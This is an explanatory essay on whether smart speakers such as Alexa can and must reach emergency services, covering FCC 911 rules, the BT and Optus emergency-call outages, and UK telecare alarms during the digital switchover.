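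The main objection is cost, which depends heavily on what the rule requires. In an invented example, a mobile connection and a backup battery add $30 in parts and $3 a month in service to a $50 speaker, raising its total cost over five years from $50 to $260. An increase anywhere near that size would make the speaker too expensive for some of the people the rule was meant to protect, and for them a cheap speaker that works on most days is better than none. Requiring only a recorded message about a lost connection would add almost nothing to the price.

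Companies might also avoid a new duty by removing features. If a speaker falls under the European Accessibility Act because it can place calls, its maker can probably avoid the Act's requirements by removing that feature. That would be a serious loss, since calls and messages were among Alexa's most reliable functions in Mahmood and colleagues' study.

Another objection is about who should decide. *Proposal to add new definitions to EN301549 run counter to Standards Mandate*, a comment submitted to ETSI, argues that ETSI may not extend the requirement for real-time text (text that appears on the other person's screen as the sender types) to AI and bots, because the Act doesn't go that far. The November 2025 draft nevertheless includes a note applying the requirement to voice conversations with software at one end. Whether or not the comment is right, a duty to provide a backup connection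 would go much further beyond the Act, and legislators should be the ones to create it.

Existing laws limit the burden on companies. The European Accessibility Act excuses them from disproportionate costs, and the European Parliament's summary describes lighter obligations for very small firms. Section 716 requires only what companies can achieve with reasonable effort or expense.

There is a strong case for requiring features that need little more than software, such as announcing a lost connection aloud and letting users call chosen contacts even when their account is locked. Legislators could apply the announcement rule to every smart speaker, with or without calling, so that makers couldn't avoid it by removing calling. A mobile connection and a battery are too expensive to require in every kitchen speaker, but it would be reasonable to require them in products sold as a way to get help.

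## Smart speakers and emergency calls under telephone law

An Amazon Echo can call a relative, a doctor or a pizza shop, but by default it can't call 911, as a home phone must be able to. Telephone law determines which services must connect emergency calls, and the American rules may well cover smart speakers that currently don't connect them.

### What an emergency call needs

In 2017 the FCC said Americans expect a 911 call to reach the right emergency call centre and to deliver the caller's call-back details and a location precise enough to send help quickly. All of this is harder with a speaker that works on any Wi-Fi network.

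The United States has more than 6,000 emergency call centres, according to a Bloomberg BNA article on smart speakers that telecommunications lawyer Laura Phillips wrote shortly before the rules changed in 2019. A landline is connected to a known address, so the phone company knows which centre serves it. A smart speaker bought in Ohio also works in Texas, and its owner may never tell anyone that it has moved.

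The ambulance crew then needs an address. The FCC's standard is a "dispatchable location", meaning a validated street address plus any detail needed to find the caller, such as an apartment number. Phillips noted that speakers lack GPS, which mobile phones can use to determine their location. A speaker usually has only the address someone entered during setup.

If an emergency call drops, the operator needs a number to call back. Most speakers had no ordinary phone number when Phillips was writing, so the woman on the floor would have to get through the wake word, the speech recognition and the connection again.

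### The US definition of an internet phone service

A smart speaker's 911 duties depend on whether its calling feature is "interconnected VoIP". The FCC's *Implementing Kari's Law and RAY BAUM'S Act* (2019) contains the four-part definition from section 9.3 of the agency's rules.

| The service | A speaker that can dial ordinary numbers |
|---|---|
| Enables two-way voice communication in real time | Yes |
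| Requires a broadband connection from the user's location | Yes, the home internet connection |
| Requires internet-compatible equipment on the user's premises | Yes, the speaker itself |
| Permits users generally to receive calls from the public telephone network and to "terminate" calls to it, meaning deliver them to ordinary phones | Some speakers do both, others only make calls |

Before 2019, a service that could only make calls did not meet the fourth element and had no 911 duties. A company could also avoid those duties by selling outgoing and incoming calls as two separate services, which the FCC's *Implementing Kari's Law and Section 506 of RAY BAUM'S Act* (2019) describes as "a regulatory sleight of hand". The order changed the test, for 911 purposes only, to cover any service that meets the first three elements and lets users generally make calls to the public network. Providers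 of outgoing-only services had two years to comply.

The older definition still applies outside the 911 rules, so a speaker that can only dial out counts as interconnected for 911 but non-interconnected under Section 716, the accessibility law for internet calls and messages.

### A speaker that dials almost everyone except 911

According to Amazon's *Make Alexa Calls with Your Voice*, Alexa won't dial emergency numbers, premium-rate numbers, three-digit codes such as 211, or numbers outside the United States, Britain, Canada and Mexico. It can dial most others.

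The argument that the 911 rules cover Alexa Calling is fairly strong. The service seems to meet the first three elements, and it surely lets users "generally" call the network, since it reaches nearly every American phone, even though it excludes 911.

The history of the wording supports this reading. The FCC first proposed a new category for services that let users generally call 911. A company could have stayed out of that category by blocking 911 calls, and a Colorado emergency telephone authority warned that companies might design their services to avoid the duty. The FCC agreed, dropped the category and made the test depend on ordinary calls instead.

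Amazon could argue that the duty covers calls that a user starts by "dialing 911" and that talking to an assistant isn't dialling, but this seems weak, since speech is the only way to dial on a speaker without a keypad. The 2019 order left open whether any particular speaker falls under the rule. It also excluded services that never connect to the public telephone network, so the rule doesn't cover calls from one Echo to another.

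### What the rules would ask of a speaker

If the rules cover a speaker, its provider must pass on 911 calls along with the caller's location. The FCC's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a service is fixed only if the user can't move the device, so a speaker that anyone can unplug and carry to another house is non-fixed. Its provider must send a dispatchable location automatically if that is technically feasible. Otherwise it can send the customer's registered address or other information, such as coordinates, that identifies the street address and approximate position in a large building. If a good-faith effort to find the location fails, the provider can route the call to a national centre where an operator asks the caller for their location, which is a poor option for a person with severe dysarthria.

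A provider that relies on registered addresses must offer at least one way to update them using only the equipment that the service needs. For a speaker without a screen, this presumably means by voice, and few other rules come as close to forbidding providers from requiring an app.

The provider must also check whether the device has moved, but the FCC agreed with Apple that the check is required only when somebody calls 911. A speaker could therefore wait to ask its owner for her new address until she has fallen and is calling for help. It would be much better to ask when the speaker first joins a different Wi-Fi network.

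Customers must also get a prominent warning that 911 may not work if they move the device or lose power or internet access. A sticker on or near the speaker satisfies the rules, but a blind customer can't read it.

### The Tin Can order

Tin Can makes an internet phone designed mainly for children. The phones can call each other over a closed network, and a parent can also approve a few ordinary phone numbers. In May 2025 the company asked the FCC to declare that calling approved numbers was not interconnected VoIP, or else to waive the interconnected VoIP rules.

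On 17 April 2026, the FCC said in *Far Homes, Inc. d/b/a Tin Can, Petition for Declaratory Ruling* that it didn't have enough technical detail to decide whether the definition applied to Tin Can. Tin Can has a better argument than Amazon that it falls outside the definition, because a child who can call only a handful of approved numbers can hardly call the network "generally".

The FCC granted part of the waiver anyway, for two years or until the service has 250,000 subscribers, whichever comes first.

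| Waived | Not waived, where the rules apply |
|---|---|
| Daily reports on the network during disasters | All 911 duties |
| Applying for permission to end the service | Telling customers before the service ends |
| Letting customers take their number to another company | Access to relay operators by dialling 711 |
| Some detailed privacy procedures | The basic duty to protect customers' information |
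| Rules against artificially inflated call traffic | Reports of large outages |

One of the FCC's reasons was that few of Tin Can's subscribers, who are parents of young children, were likely to use it as their "sole voice service". Widespread harm was therefore unlikely, and if the service shut down, families could use their other phones.

This is true of a parent with a mobile phone, but less true of her son, who may be home alone after school with no other phone he can use. The FCC considered the alternatives available to the person who pays for the service, who is often elsewhere when the child needs it. Tin Can's petition also mentioned "other populations" whose caretakers might consider unrestricted calling unsafe. Adults with dementia are an obvious example, and a phone limited to trusted numbers could well be the only phone for one who lives alone.

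The same reasoning can help people with no alternative interface, because relief from a rule that is acceptable when customers have another phone is much harder to justify when they don't. The order doesn't establish this as a principle, but a company that sold a voice-only phone to people with quadriplegia could not easily repeat Tin Can's argument. Even for Tin Can, the FCC kept the duties that matter most to someone with a single service, including 911, relay access and advance notice.

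Rules based on widespread harm can still miss these users, because harm to a few hundred people who each depend on one device isn't widespread. The threshold for reporting outages has the same limitation. An outage must last at least 30 minutes and potentially affect 900,000 user-minutes of calling, which is equivalent to 30,000 people for half an hour, so a fault that cuts off one person's account is far too small to qualify.

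### Urgent Response and the other speakers

Amazon sells a substitute for 911 called Urgent Response as part of its Emergency Assist subscription. The subscription cost $5.99 a month at launch, according to Reviewed's *Amazon's latest service adds hands-free emergency assistance to Alexa devices*, and GearBrain (2025) listed it at $7.99.

Amazon's *Urgent Response FAQs* explains that the agent who answers a call for help finds out what is wrong and confirms the address before requesting emergency responders. The agent also receives the smart speaker's name, so a user who names it "upstairs hall" would give responders a rough idea of where to look. Users can store medical conditions and instructions for entering the home.

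During an Alexa Emergency Assist call, Amazon alerts up to 25 emergency contacts. According to Amazon's *Add or Remove Emergency Contacts in Alexa Emergency Assist*, they get a text message and an app notification with the time of the call and the device it came from, then another notification when the call ends.

The service works less well for someone who can't talk, because help isn't sent automatically and someone has to describe the emergency to the agent. If the line drops before that, the agent may call the smart speaker back, and the call gets through even in Do Not Disturb mode. If nobody answers, the agent phones up to three emergency contacts and asks for permission to send help. Amazon doesn't explain what the agent does if none of them answers, which may happen at night. If the agent can hear the caller but not understand her, it may use the stored address to request help, so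 a caller who can only groan may be more likely to get help than one who is silent.

Urgent Response is available only in the 50 states and needs power and an internet connection. Users update their emergency address in the Alexa app, which would not be enough on its own for a service covered by the FCC's 911 rules. People can't casually test 911, but anyone can say "Alexa, test the emergency helpline" to check whether a particular speaker works.

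Linking a mobile number to Alexa may be another way to reach 911 from an Echo. AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile customers can link their numbers and make calls through the speaker. Amazon mentions this when explaining why Alexa can't dial 911, but doesn't say that 911 works over a linked number, so it isn't safe to assume that it does.

*The most important call*, in RCR Wireless News, reported that Google's speakers could at first make calls but not receive them. The FCC brought this kind of service under its rules in 2019. Google later sold emergency calling to subscribers as a feature of its phone app. Apple's HomePod has traditionally placed calls through the owner's iPhone, which must be switched on and connected but need not be within reach. A household should rely on either company's speakers for spoken emergency calls only if the company confirms that the calls work in its country.

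A speaker that can't call 911 should at least say so when asked, and offer to call someone it can reach. It can say "I can't call 911. Shall I call Anna?" in three seconds.

### Calling for help without speech

People who can't speak on the phone can contact emergency services in other ways, including text-to-911 and real-time text. When someone texts 911 from a mobile phone, the carrier must include the best location it can. Real-time text sends each character as the caller types it, so if the caller passes out mid-sentence, the operator has already read the first part.

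A caller using a relay service types or signs to an operator, who speaks to the emergency call centre and passes back its replies. Americans can reach a relay service by dialling 711, but Amazon excludes three-digit numbers from Echo calling, which seems to rule this out.

The FCC requires internet relay services to answer emergency calls before all others. The service must send the emergency centre the caller's number and location, the service's name and the operator's identification number. If the caller or the centre is disconnected, the operator must reconnect them immediately. These would be good rules for any assistant that hands an emergency to a person. Amazon is less clear about dropped calls. It writes in one answer that the agent "may attempt" to call back and in another that the agent will.

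Urgent Response also accepts text, but only to start a call. Amazon says users who are unable to speak can type "Call for help" in the Alexa app, which requires a phone within reach and a way to type. A man whose cerebral palsy makes his speech unclear could not rely on either voice or text if he fell far from his phone.

A speaker could help him by placing an ordinary voice call and playing a message that he recorded or approved beforehand: "The caller has cerebral palsy and can hear you. He will knock once for yes." The 2019 order does not require outgoing-only services to send texts to 911. But the FCC (2026) says the internet-based networks now replacing the old 911 system will carry text, video and data, so a speaker could perhaps one day send the same information in writing.

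### Europe, Britain and the 999 outage

The European Electronic Communications Code, adopted in 2018, is more direct than the American definition. It requires any public service that lets people call ordinary phone numbers to connect them to 112 free of charge, and it requires equivalent access to emergency services for disabled people. This wording appears to cover a speaker that can dial ordinary numbers, even if it cannot receive calls. The European Accessibility Act also requires services that offer voice calls to offer real-time text, although governments have until June 2027 to make their 112 centres accessible.

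British phone companies have similar duties under conditions set by Ofcom, the communications regulator. BT connects 999 and 112 calls for the whole country and also provides the relay service for deaf and speech-impaired people.

On Sunday 25 June 2023, a fault disrupted BT's emergency call handling from 06:24 to 16:56. Ofcom's *BT fined £17.5m for 999 call-handling failures* (2024) reports that nearly 14,000 call attempts from 12,392 callers failed. That is about 1.1 failed attempts per caller, so most callers had only one failed attempt. Some presumably got through on the next try and others gave up, but these figures don't show how many did each.

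Calls failed at different stages. According to ITV News' *BT fined £17.5 million for 'catastrophic failure' of 999 call system* (2024), the fault logged call handlers out of the system and cut off some calls after handlers had transferred them to the emergency services. These callers had already spoken to someone and could reasonably have believed help was on the way.

Ofcom found that BT's backup, a disaster recovery platform, had too little capacity and too few functions for the demand BT should have expected, according to Morningstar's *UK telecoms regulator fines BT over emergency services call outage*. BT also lacked adequate warning systems and procedures for judging how serious an incident was.

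The outage also disrupted text relay calls. A hearing caller who couldn't get through to 999 could still phone a neighbour, but a deaf person who relied on text relay needed it for both calls, so a single fault could block both. A count of failed calls would not show this difference. Ofcom's *Investigation into BT following 999 emergency call service outage* (2023) examined BT's duties to disabled customers as well as its duty to keep emergency calls available.

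### Should speakers have to call 911?

The argument for access starts from the death of Kari Hunt, whose estranged husband attacked and killed her in a Texas motel room in 2013. Her nine-year-old daughter dialled 911 four times, as she had learned to do, but no call went through because the motel's phones required a 9 first. Congress responded with Kari's Law, which requires phone systems in places such as hotels and offices to connect 911 directly. A user who says "Alexa, call 911" is in much the same position as the girl, since both are doing what they were taught to do on a device that can make other calls.

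Opponents answer that people don't expect to reach 911 this way. Microsoft told the FCC that Skype users in Australia, Denmark, Finland and the UK, where the service had offered emergency calls, made only 1,788 of them in 23 months. It added that many lasted less than a minute, which suggested accidents or misuse. The FCC could not reconcile the total with Microsoft's figure of 2,000 calls under a minute, and it took the calls as evidence that some people needed the feature. A short call can also come from someone who can't speak or whose connection drops. Most Skype users probably also had a phone, so the numbers are weak evidence about people who have only a speaker.

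The survey evidence on the other side isn't strong either. In one survey of 250 people, 63% wanted to be able to contact 911 through devices on their home broadband, but the company that commissioned the survey sells technology for locating such calls.

Accidental calls are a more serious objection to voice devices. In the study by Mahmood and colleagues, Alexa woke 15 times when nobody had addressed it, in 15 homes over four weeks, or about 13 times per home per year. If one in a thousand of these activations led to an accidental 911 call, and 50 million homes had such a speaker, there would be 650,000 needless calls a year, or about two a week for each of the 6,000 centres. At one in a hundred, each centre would get about three a day. Both fractions are guesses, but they show why makers would have to measure the rate before switching the feature on everywhere.

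A confirmation question could prevent some of these calls. If we assume, as in the earlier example of a call for help, a 60% chance that the smart speaker understood the user correctly, calling at once is best as long as a needless 911 call is less than about four times as harmful as a needless call to the daughter. Above that, it is better to ask "Shall I call 911?" and treat silence as yes. But if the television wakes a speaker in an empty room, nobody will answer the question, and the speaker will call 911 needlessly. A reasonable compromise is to put clear requests for 911 straight through and send unclear ones to an agent who can listen first, which would give services like Urgent Response a role alongside 911.

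Wrong locations can also do harm, because they send ambulances to the wrong house and make them unavailable to others. But most speakers stay in one place for years, so a registered address will usually be right. Microsoft also warned that pranksters could register a false address to send the police to someone's door. The FCC found this implausible because internet phone services already collected registered addresses and it had seen no evidence of such a problem.

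The remaining objection is cost. Phillips feared that thousands of emergency call centres would have to replace equipment to handle calls without a location or call-back number. The FCC accepted the argument that reaching 911 matters more than being able to reconnect a dropped call. Amazon has since solved much of the problem for its own subscribers, because Urgent Response has a registered address and its agents can call the speaker back. Connecting these functions to public call centres would still cost money, and free 911 calls would compete with Amazon's subscription of about $96 a year, but the technology is no longer a convincing excuse for not offering them.

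The main risk of a strict duty is that makers would remove calls to ordinary numbers, and the woman would lose her way of reaching her daughter. Before anyone writes a new rule, the FCC could decide whether the existing one covers a speaker that dials nearly every number except 911. Tin Can's petition had too little technical detail for the agency to rule on a children's phone, but the agency could ask Amazon, Google and Apple for the details it needs about their speakers.

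## Emergency calls that failed in the 2025 Optus outage

Under Australian rules, phone companies must carry calls to 000, the national emergency number, and if one mobile network can't take a call, another should. On 18 September 2025, both safeguards failed for most people who dialled 000 through part of the network run by Optus, the country's second-largest phone company. The failure lasted almost 14 hours, during which ordinary calls kept working.

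Of 605 callers, 455 did not get through (James, *Early warnings not heeded in deadly triple-zero outage*). Official counts of the deaths differ. Optus said early on that the outage had probably caused four (Reuters, *Crisis worsens for Australian telco Optus after another emergency call outage*, 2025). A deputy secretary of the communications department told the Senate that three deaths were linked to it (Chisholm, *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*). Optus later put the number at two (The Point, *Triple Zero should be brought under government control, Senate inquiry recommends*), and coroners were still investigating in September 2026. A linked death is one that followed a failed call, and it may be impossible to tell whether an ambulance would have saved the person.

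### A firewall upgrade without a diversion

Optus's board commissioned Kerry Schott, an experienced executive, to review the outage. TelSoc's *News and Events* gives a detailed account of her findings.

Optus had asked its contractor Nokia to upgrade 18 firewalls, which filter network traffic. The first 15 upgrades went well. The 16th firewall, at an exchange in South Australia, was of a type that engineers normally upgrade without isolating it from the network, and they had already upgraded six that way. This time an Optus engineer decided to isolate it "to err on the side of caution".

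Isolating the firewall meant locking a gateway that carried phone calls, so somebody had to divert the calls first. Optus did not make this clear in its instructions. Nokia chose a procedure from 2022 that did not automatically include the diversion, and three reviewers missed the omission. Nokia locked the gateway shortly after midnight and planned the upgrade for the following night, which left the fault in place all day.

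Ordinary calls failed briefly, until phones registered with a second gateway and stayed connected to it. But each 000 call needs a new registration, and when the first gateway doesn't respond, the phone has to choose another route again. Someone could therefore call a friend normally and then fail to reach an ambulance on the same phone.

### Why phones did not move to another network

Moving an emergency call to any available network is called "camp-on". Only 66 of the 605 callers reached 000 this way, through the rival companies Telstra and TPG. Another 84 got through by a different path within Optus.

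Optus's nationwide outage in November 2023 had exposed a related weakness. The company's 4G and 5G towers shut down but its 3G towers stayed on, and some phones kept trying those towers instead of moving to a working network. New rules on "wilting" require companies to take towers out of service so that phones look for another network. Chisholm told the Senate that the rules were due to take effect on 1 November 2025, six weeks after the second outage. They might not have helped in that outage, because the towers were still carrying ordinary calls.

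During the September 2025 outage, phones still had an Optus signal and the network did almost everything except connect 000 calls, so there was no loss of signal to prompt the phones to try Telstra. Schott found that what a phone did after a 000 call failed depended on the phone, the network's timing settings and how the two interacted.

Optus's engineers tried to reproduce this in a laboratory with Apple and Samsung phones, the most common brands on its network. EFTM, an Australian technology website, quotes their early results at length.

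| Phone | What the network did | What the phone did |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | Rejected the call within 10 seconds | Tried a second network address and reached 000 |
| Apple | Gave no response for 10 to 12 seconds | Looked for 3G, then either connected through another company or kept searching |
| Samsung | Either of these | Tried a second network address and also looked for 3G |

The phones were searching for 3G networks, which Australia's phone companies had finished closing in October 2024. Apple phones that kept searching did not always reach 000, and those that did took 40 to 60 seconds. Successful calls from Samsung phones often took as long to connect.

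A quick rejection was more useful to the Apple phones than no response because it signalled that this route had failed and they should try another.

### The ten-second timer

The emergency inactivity timer controls how long an emergency call keeps trying to connect. Optus's network allowed 10 seconds, while other networks allowed 150 to 600, according to iTnews' *Optus review uncovers 40-60 second delay with emergency calling camp-on*.

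Optus had cut its timer from 600 seconds to solve an earlier problem with emergency calls. According to Schott, quoted in Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), the regulator was concerned that Google Pixel 6A phones running Android 12 could not reach 000 again after a failed call. Google told owners to install Android 13, which fixed the fault, but Optus also shortened the timer for every phone on its network so that phones would retry sooner.

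The short timer may well have made the outage worse. If a phone needs 40 seconds or more to find another network, a ten-second limit could interrupt the search, and according to TelSoc's summary, the timer appears to have made camp-on less likely. Schott found no other significant difference between Optus's network and its rivals' in handling 000 calls.

That comparison is weaker than it sounds because the other networks did not have a locked gateway that day, so there is no success rate to compare with Optus's 25%. The laboratory results are for phones on the ten-second setting. To measure the timer's effect, engineers would have to expose the same phones to the same fault with the timer at 600 seconds and count how many more calls got through. The futile search for 3G was a separate problem that a longer timer wouldn't remove. Schott herself doubted that the camp-on failure was only an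 Optus problem.

Optus has gone back to 600 seconds, which is a reasonable precaution, although the original problem could return for anyone who still has a Pixel 6A running Android 12.

### Waiting in silence

Five people phoned Optus during the outage to say they couldn't reach 000. According to EFTM, Schott listened to these calls and wrote that the response on their phones had been "one of complete silence". She thought people in an emergency were unlikely to wait through 40 to 60 seconds of silence.

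According to EFTM, hanging up and redialling restarts the phone's search for another network. Suppose a phone needs 50 seconds to find one, and its owner gives up after 20 seconds each time. She could make about 30 attempts in ten minutes and all of them would fail, but her first call would have connected within a minute if she had waited. By contrast, an older person who repeats a request to Alexa has some chance of success each time.

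Nobody knows how many of the 455 callers gave up too soon, because some phones might never have connected and some callers may have been out of range of the other networks. An abandoned call also doesn't look unusual to the people running the service. Triple Zero received 14.6 million calls in 2025 and answered 11.7 million, according to the Department of Infrastructure's *Triple Zero Custodian Supplementary Submission to the Environment and Communications References Committee* (2026), which attributes the difference to misdials, callers hanging up and similar causes.

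Schott recommended telling all customers about the possible delay. Few people will remember such a notice while someone is having a heart attack, so it would be better to tell them during the call. The phone could play a stored message, which needs no network: "Still trying to reach 000. Stay on the line. This can take a minute."

When Telstra's network failed in July 2026, some people who called 000 did hear an error message while their phones tried another network, according to The Nightly's *Telstra Australia outage sparks triple-0 emergency as new fault emerges*. An error message that doesn't ask callers to wait could make them hang up even sooner than silence would. Telstra separately advised customers to wait or to call again from a different phone, but the second suggestion doesn't help someone who can reach only one phone.

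### Alerts during planned work

The first alert came minutes after work on the firewall upgrade began, and Nokia's engineers attributed it to the upgrade. After a second alert about half an hour later, Optus opened an incident and asked whether the firewall work was the cause, but nobody investigated further. Checks after the work showed that call failures were rising, but the engineers missed this too.

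Schott called it astounding that staff could overlook alerts because of the upgrade, when the upgrade might be causing the problem. Surfing Complexity, a blog about how complex systems fail, objects that such signals are often ambiguous and a fault is easy to see on a graph afterwards. It adds that the engineers correctly followed the procedure their colleagues had chosen and reviewed, so blaming carelessness explains little. The objection is fair, and it strengthens the case for a better check. Planned work produces many harmless alerts, and engineers need a quick way to tell which ones matter. A test call to 000 from the area served by the gateway would have shown that night whether these alerts did.

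Optus also counted 000 calls as a single national total, which hid a failure in a few regions. Telstra, which answers 000 calls for all the phone companies, didn't notice the outage either. iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage* reports that Telstra answers about 32,000 calls a day. At that rate, it would expect nearly 19,000 in 14 hours, so 455 missing calls are a drop of about 2.4%, well within normal variation. Telstra told the Senate inquiry that it had found no evidence of failed calls in its own systems, which those calls had never reached.

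### Five complaints

The five customers who phoned Optus between 10:13am and 2:11pm all described the fault correctly. The call centre passed none of their complaints on because its script focused on whether the caller was in immediate danger. That is a sensible first question, but people who ring a phone company to report a failed emergency call have often dealt with the emergency by then. The script did not adequately cover callers who were safe but had found a dangerous fault. One caller asked for advice about buying a new phone, apparently thinking the old one was faulty.

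Optus did not test 000 calls until South Australia's ambulance service told it about the problem at 1:31pm. It declared a major incident at 1:51pm and told Nokia to unlock the gateway at 2:20pm. Calls worked again within minutes. If somebody had made a test call after the first complaint, Optus could have ended the outage up to four hours earlier.

Even then, Optus badly underestimated how many emergency calls had failed. Chisholm said the company told the department that afternoon that up to 10 calls might have been affected, and that the department learned the full extent only the next day.

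A phone company can check every complaint about 000, even though it can't treat every handset complaint as a network failure, because complaints about 000 are surely rare and checking one takes a single call. Investigating one failed call can also reveal a wider fault. In a separate case six days after the outage, a TPG customer's Samsung phone failed to connect to 000 in New South Wales. TPG and Telstra had detected no outage, but the department asked questions anyway. According to its submission, the cause was outdated software on the phone, and the inquiries that followed uncovered a fault in a group of older Samsung models, which might not reach 000 when only Vodafone's network was available. The phone companies had to block about 49,000 of these phones because an update could not fix them.

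### The lawsuit and the outage of September 2026

In July 2026 ACMA (2026), Australia's communications regulator, took Optus to the Federal Court, alleging that on 1,005 occasions the company failed to give callers access to the emergency service and to carry their calls to it. The number exceeds 455, possibly because many people tried more than once. The maximum penalty is A$250,000 per contravention, or about A$251 million for 1,005. Optus companies paid more than A$12 million after the 2023 outage. Optus (2026) said it was reviewing the claims and would respond.

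Optus's network failed again on 11 September 2026, for 76 minutes. Information Age's *Another Optus mobile outage blocks 46 Triple Zero calls* (2026) reports that about 190,000 customers could not make calls and that 46 calls to 000 failed. Optus said its monitoring had detected the fault within minutes. Optus referred the failed calls to the police, who made 41 welfare checks in Victoria, three in Tasmania and two in South Australia. Nobody needed further help.

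In a welfare check, the phone company first tries to contact the person whose emergency call failed, even if that person has stopped trying to call. If it can't reach them or confirm that they are safe, it must pass the case to the emergency services, and police may visit. Most checks find nobody in need. During the Telstra outage in July 2026, six of the 395 people checked by one evening confirmed that they needed assistance, and the check may have been the only thing that brought them help.

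The Senate inquiry into 000 reported later in September. According to The Point, the inquiry recommended a reliable way to text 000, which would help people who can't speak, and a requirement that customers can use another company's network whenever their own is down. Senators from the governing Labor party opposed the second proposal.

### A home speaker with two routes

Suppose the speaker in the woman's hall places calls over the home internet, with a mobile connection as its fallback. The Wi-Fi is working, but the company's calling service has failed. If the speaker switches only when it loses the Wi-Fi, it will keep using the broken route, much as the phones did with Optus. It should check whether her daughter's phone has started to ring, and switch to the mobile connection if it hasn't.

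If ringing normally starts within five seconds, the speaker could start a second call over the mobile connection after ten, while still trying the first, and keep whichever connects. At worst, the daughter gets two calls. Duplicate calls to an emergency call centre would do more harm because they take up operators, so for those the speaker should end the first attempt before starting the second. In either case, the fallback has to work despite whatever broke the main route, which is harder to ensure than it looks.

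The woman will probably repeat her request while she waits. The speaker should carry on with the call in progress instead of retrying the route that just failed, and tell her so: "I'm still calling Anna. The first connection didn't work, so I'm trying another." It shouldn't say that help is coming until a person has answered.

If both routes fail, the speaker should tell her, keep trying, and store the request. Once a connection returns, it can ask whether she still needs help and call her daughter if she doesn't reply, as a phone company does in a welfare check. If she says "You didn't call Anna", the assistant should treat this as a fault report, test the calling service, and send the result to the manufacturer. Telling her to check her settings could lead her to blame her own device, like the Optus customer who thought they needed a new phone.

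## Pendant alarms and smart speakers that lose their connection

People at risk of falling could wear a pendant alarm long before smart speakers existed. Pressing the button connects the wearer to a monitoring centre, where staff answer and arrange help. The industry calls this telecare, and about 2 million people in the UK use it, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Telecare National Action Plan* (2025).

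Most pendant alarms have relied on copper phone lines, which British phone companies are replacing with internet connections. Some alarms failed after the switch, and a few of these failures were fatal. Telecare providers now depend on home internet connections, as smart speakers do, but the providers have better ways to detect a lost connection.

### From the pendant to the monitoring centre

The pendant sends a radio signal to a base unit in the home, which has a microphone, a loudspeaker and an outside connection. According to the *Digital Social Alarm Protocol Guidance* from TSA, the British telecare industry's advisory body, the base unit then sends the centre a message that identifies the alarm and gives the reason it went off. Once the centre's equipment has decoded the message, a voice call begins between the base unit and an operator.

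Because the message comes first, the operator knows whose alarm it is even if the user can't speak, whereas Amazon's Urgent Response normally needs someone to describe the emergency. But with two stages, a garbled message can prevent the conversation even when the line carries speech well.

### Replacing the copper line

A copper line carries enough electricity to run a basic corded phone during a power cut. An internet line doesn't, so the call depends on the router and on equipment further along the route. TSA gives these figures for backup power in Britain:

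| Part of the route | Backup power |
|---|---|
| Digital alarm's base unit | At least 24 hours |
| Home router | None as standard; up to an hour from the batteries some companies give to vulnerable customers |
| Street cabinet, where fibre does not run to the home | 4 hours, after which engineers can usually swap the batteries |
| Telephone exchange | 7 days, from a diesel generator |

A pendant alarm works only while every part of its connection has power. In most homes, the router fails first, shutting off as soon as the power goes out, so the alarm can't call for help even if its own battery lasts 24 hours.

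A digital line may also corrupt the audible tones that older alarms use to send their messages. An adaptor socket on the router lets people plug in an old alarm, but the Department of Health and Social Care warns that its reliability depends on the alarm model, the type of tones, the phone company and the centre's equipment. An alarm that works in one house may therefore fail next door, so somebody has to test each one.

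KCOM, a regional phone company, handles the switch from analogue to digital lines well. Its engineers test the alarm before and after the switch, and if it no longer works, they return the line to analogue and stay until the service is restored. That fallback will largely disappear with the copper network. BT planned a temporary substitute that would keep a powered phone line into the home until 2030, but it doesn't work on lines that also carry broadband.

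Digital alarms send data instead of tones, and many contain a SIM card so that they can use a mobile network if the broadband fails. This fallback may not last, because British networks plan to close 2G by the end of 2033 and some have already closed 3G. Virgin Media O2 planned to begin withdrawing 2G roaming in October 2025, so alarms with roaming SIMs, which pick the strongest network, could lose one of their options without the user ever knowing.

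Moore (2026), in *Openreach*, reported that the copper network is due to close in January 2027. About a million lines had still not switched at the start of November, according to Euronews' *One million UK customers at risk as end of analogue phone line* (2026). The Department of Health and Social Care's *Telecare and the digital switchover* (2026) states that many housing providers still run analogue alarm systems.

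### Virgin Media's disconnected customers

In November and December 2023, Virgin Media told Ofcom about several serious incidents involving telecare customers it was moving to digital lines. Ofcom investigated and fined the company £23.8 million in December 2025. The fine would have been £34 million without a 30% discount, which Virgin Media received for admitting liability and settling.

Ofcom (2025) found that between August 2022 and December 2023, Virgin Media did not properly identify and record which customers had telecare, so some of them went through the switch without the support they needed. The company also disconnected customers it knew had telecare if they had not engaged with the switch. While they were disconnected, their alarms could not reach a monitoring centre.

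Ofcom wrote that the disconnections put "thousands of vulnerable customers at a direct risk of harm". The BBC's *Virgin Media fined £24m for leaving vulnerable customers 'at risk of harm'* reports that neither Ofcom nor the company gave an exact number or said how long people were at risk. Virgin Media later contacted 42,991 telecare customers to help them switch, but that is not the number of people it cut off.

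Designers of assistants can learn more from the second failing, which was that Virgin Media treated customers' silence as a reason to disconnect them. A customer may leave letters unanswered because she has dementia, can't see well enough to read them, or is in hospital, so people who don't answer are likely to include many of those who most need the alarm. Virgin Media has since replaced disconnection with repeated attempts to make contact, and is working with councils on what to do about people who still haven't responded when the old network closes.

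Ofcom based the fine on a rule that companies must follow their own policies for treating vulnerable customers fairly. It also considered the rule requiring uninterrupted access to emergency organisations. Ofcom's *Investigation into Virgin Media’s compliance with rules relating to vulnerable consumers* (2023) states that it made no finding under that rule, as a matter of administrative priority. A pendant calls a monitoring centre rather than 999, and the Department of Health and Social Care says phone companies have no regulatory duty to provide uninterrupted access for telecare devices. The pendant call that a frail person is most likely to make may therefore have less protection than the 999 call she would make if she could reach her phone.

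Other companies have also had trouble identifying telecare customers. Telecompaper's *Ofcom secures telecare customer commitments from BT* reports that Ofcom was concerned about possible mistakes by BT's agents when they asked customers about telecare before a switch. Phone companies can also match their records against the numbers that alarms dial to reach monitoring centres. This should be more reliable than asking, since analogue alarms normally make a test call every 28 days, and the customer doesn't have to answer anything.

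Under the UK government's *Public Switched Telephone Network charter*, the largest phone companies have promised not to move any telecare user off the old network until the phone company, the customer or the telecare company confirms that the user has a working alarm. In a pilot, engineers successfully moved more than a thousand telecare customers. Openreach (2025), which runs most of Britain's phone lines, announced that it would extend the service nationwide that October. However, the charter is voluntary, and the old network's closing date puts pressure on companies to finish.

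### Checking the connection before anyone needs it

Someone with an unsupervised alarm may discover that it is dead only when she presses the button. Equipment at both ends of a supervised connection exchanges regular automatic signals, so that a missing signal reveals the fault. TSA recommends several kinds of check:

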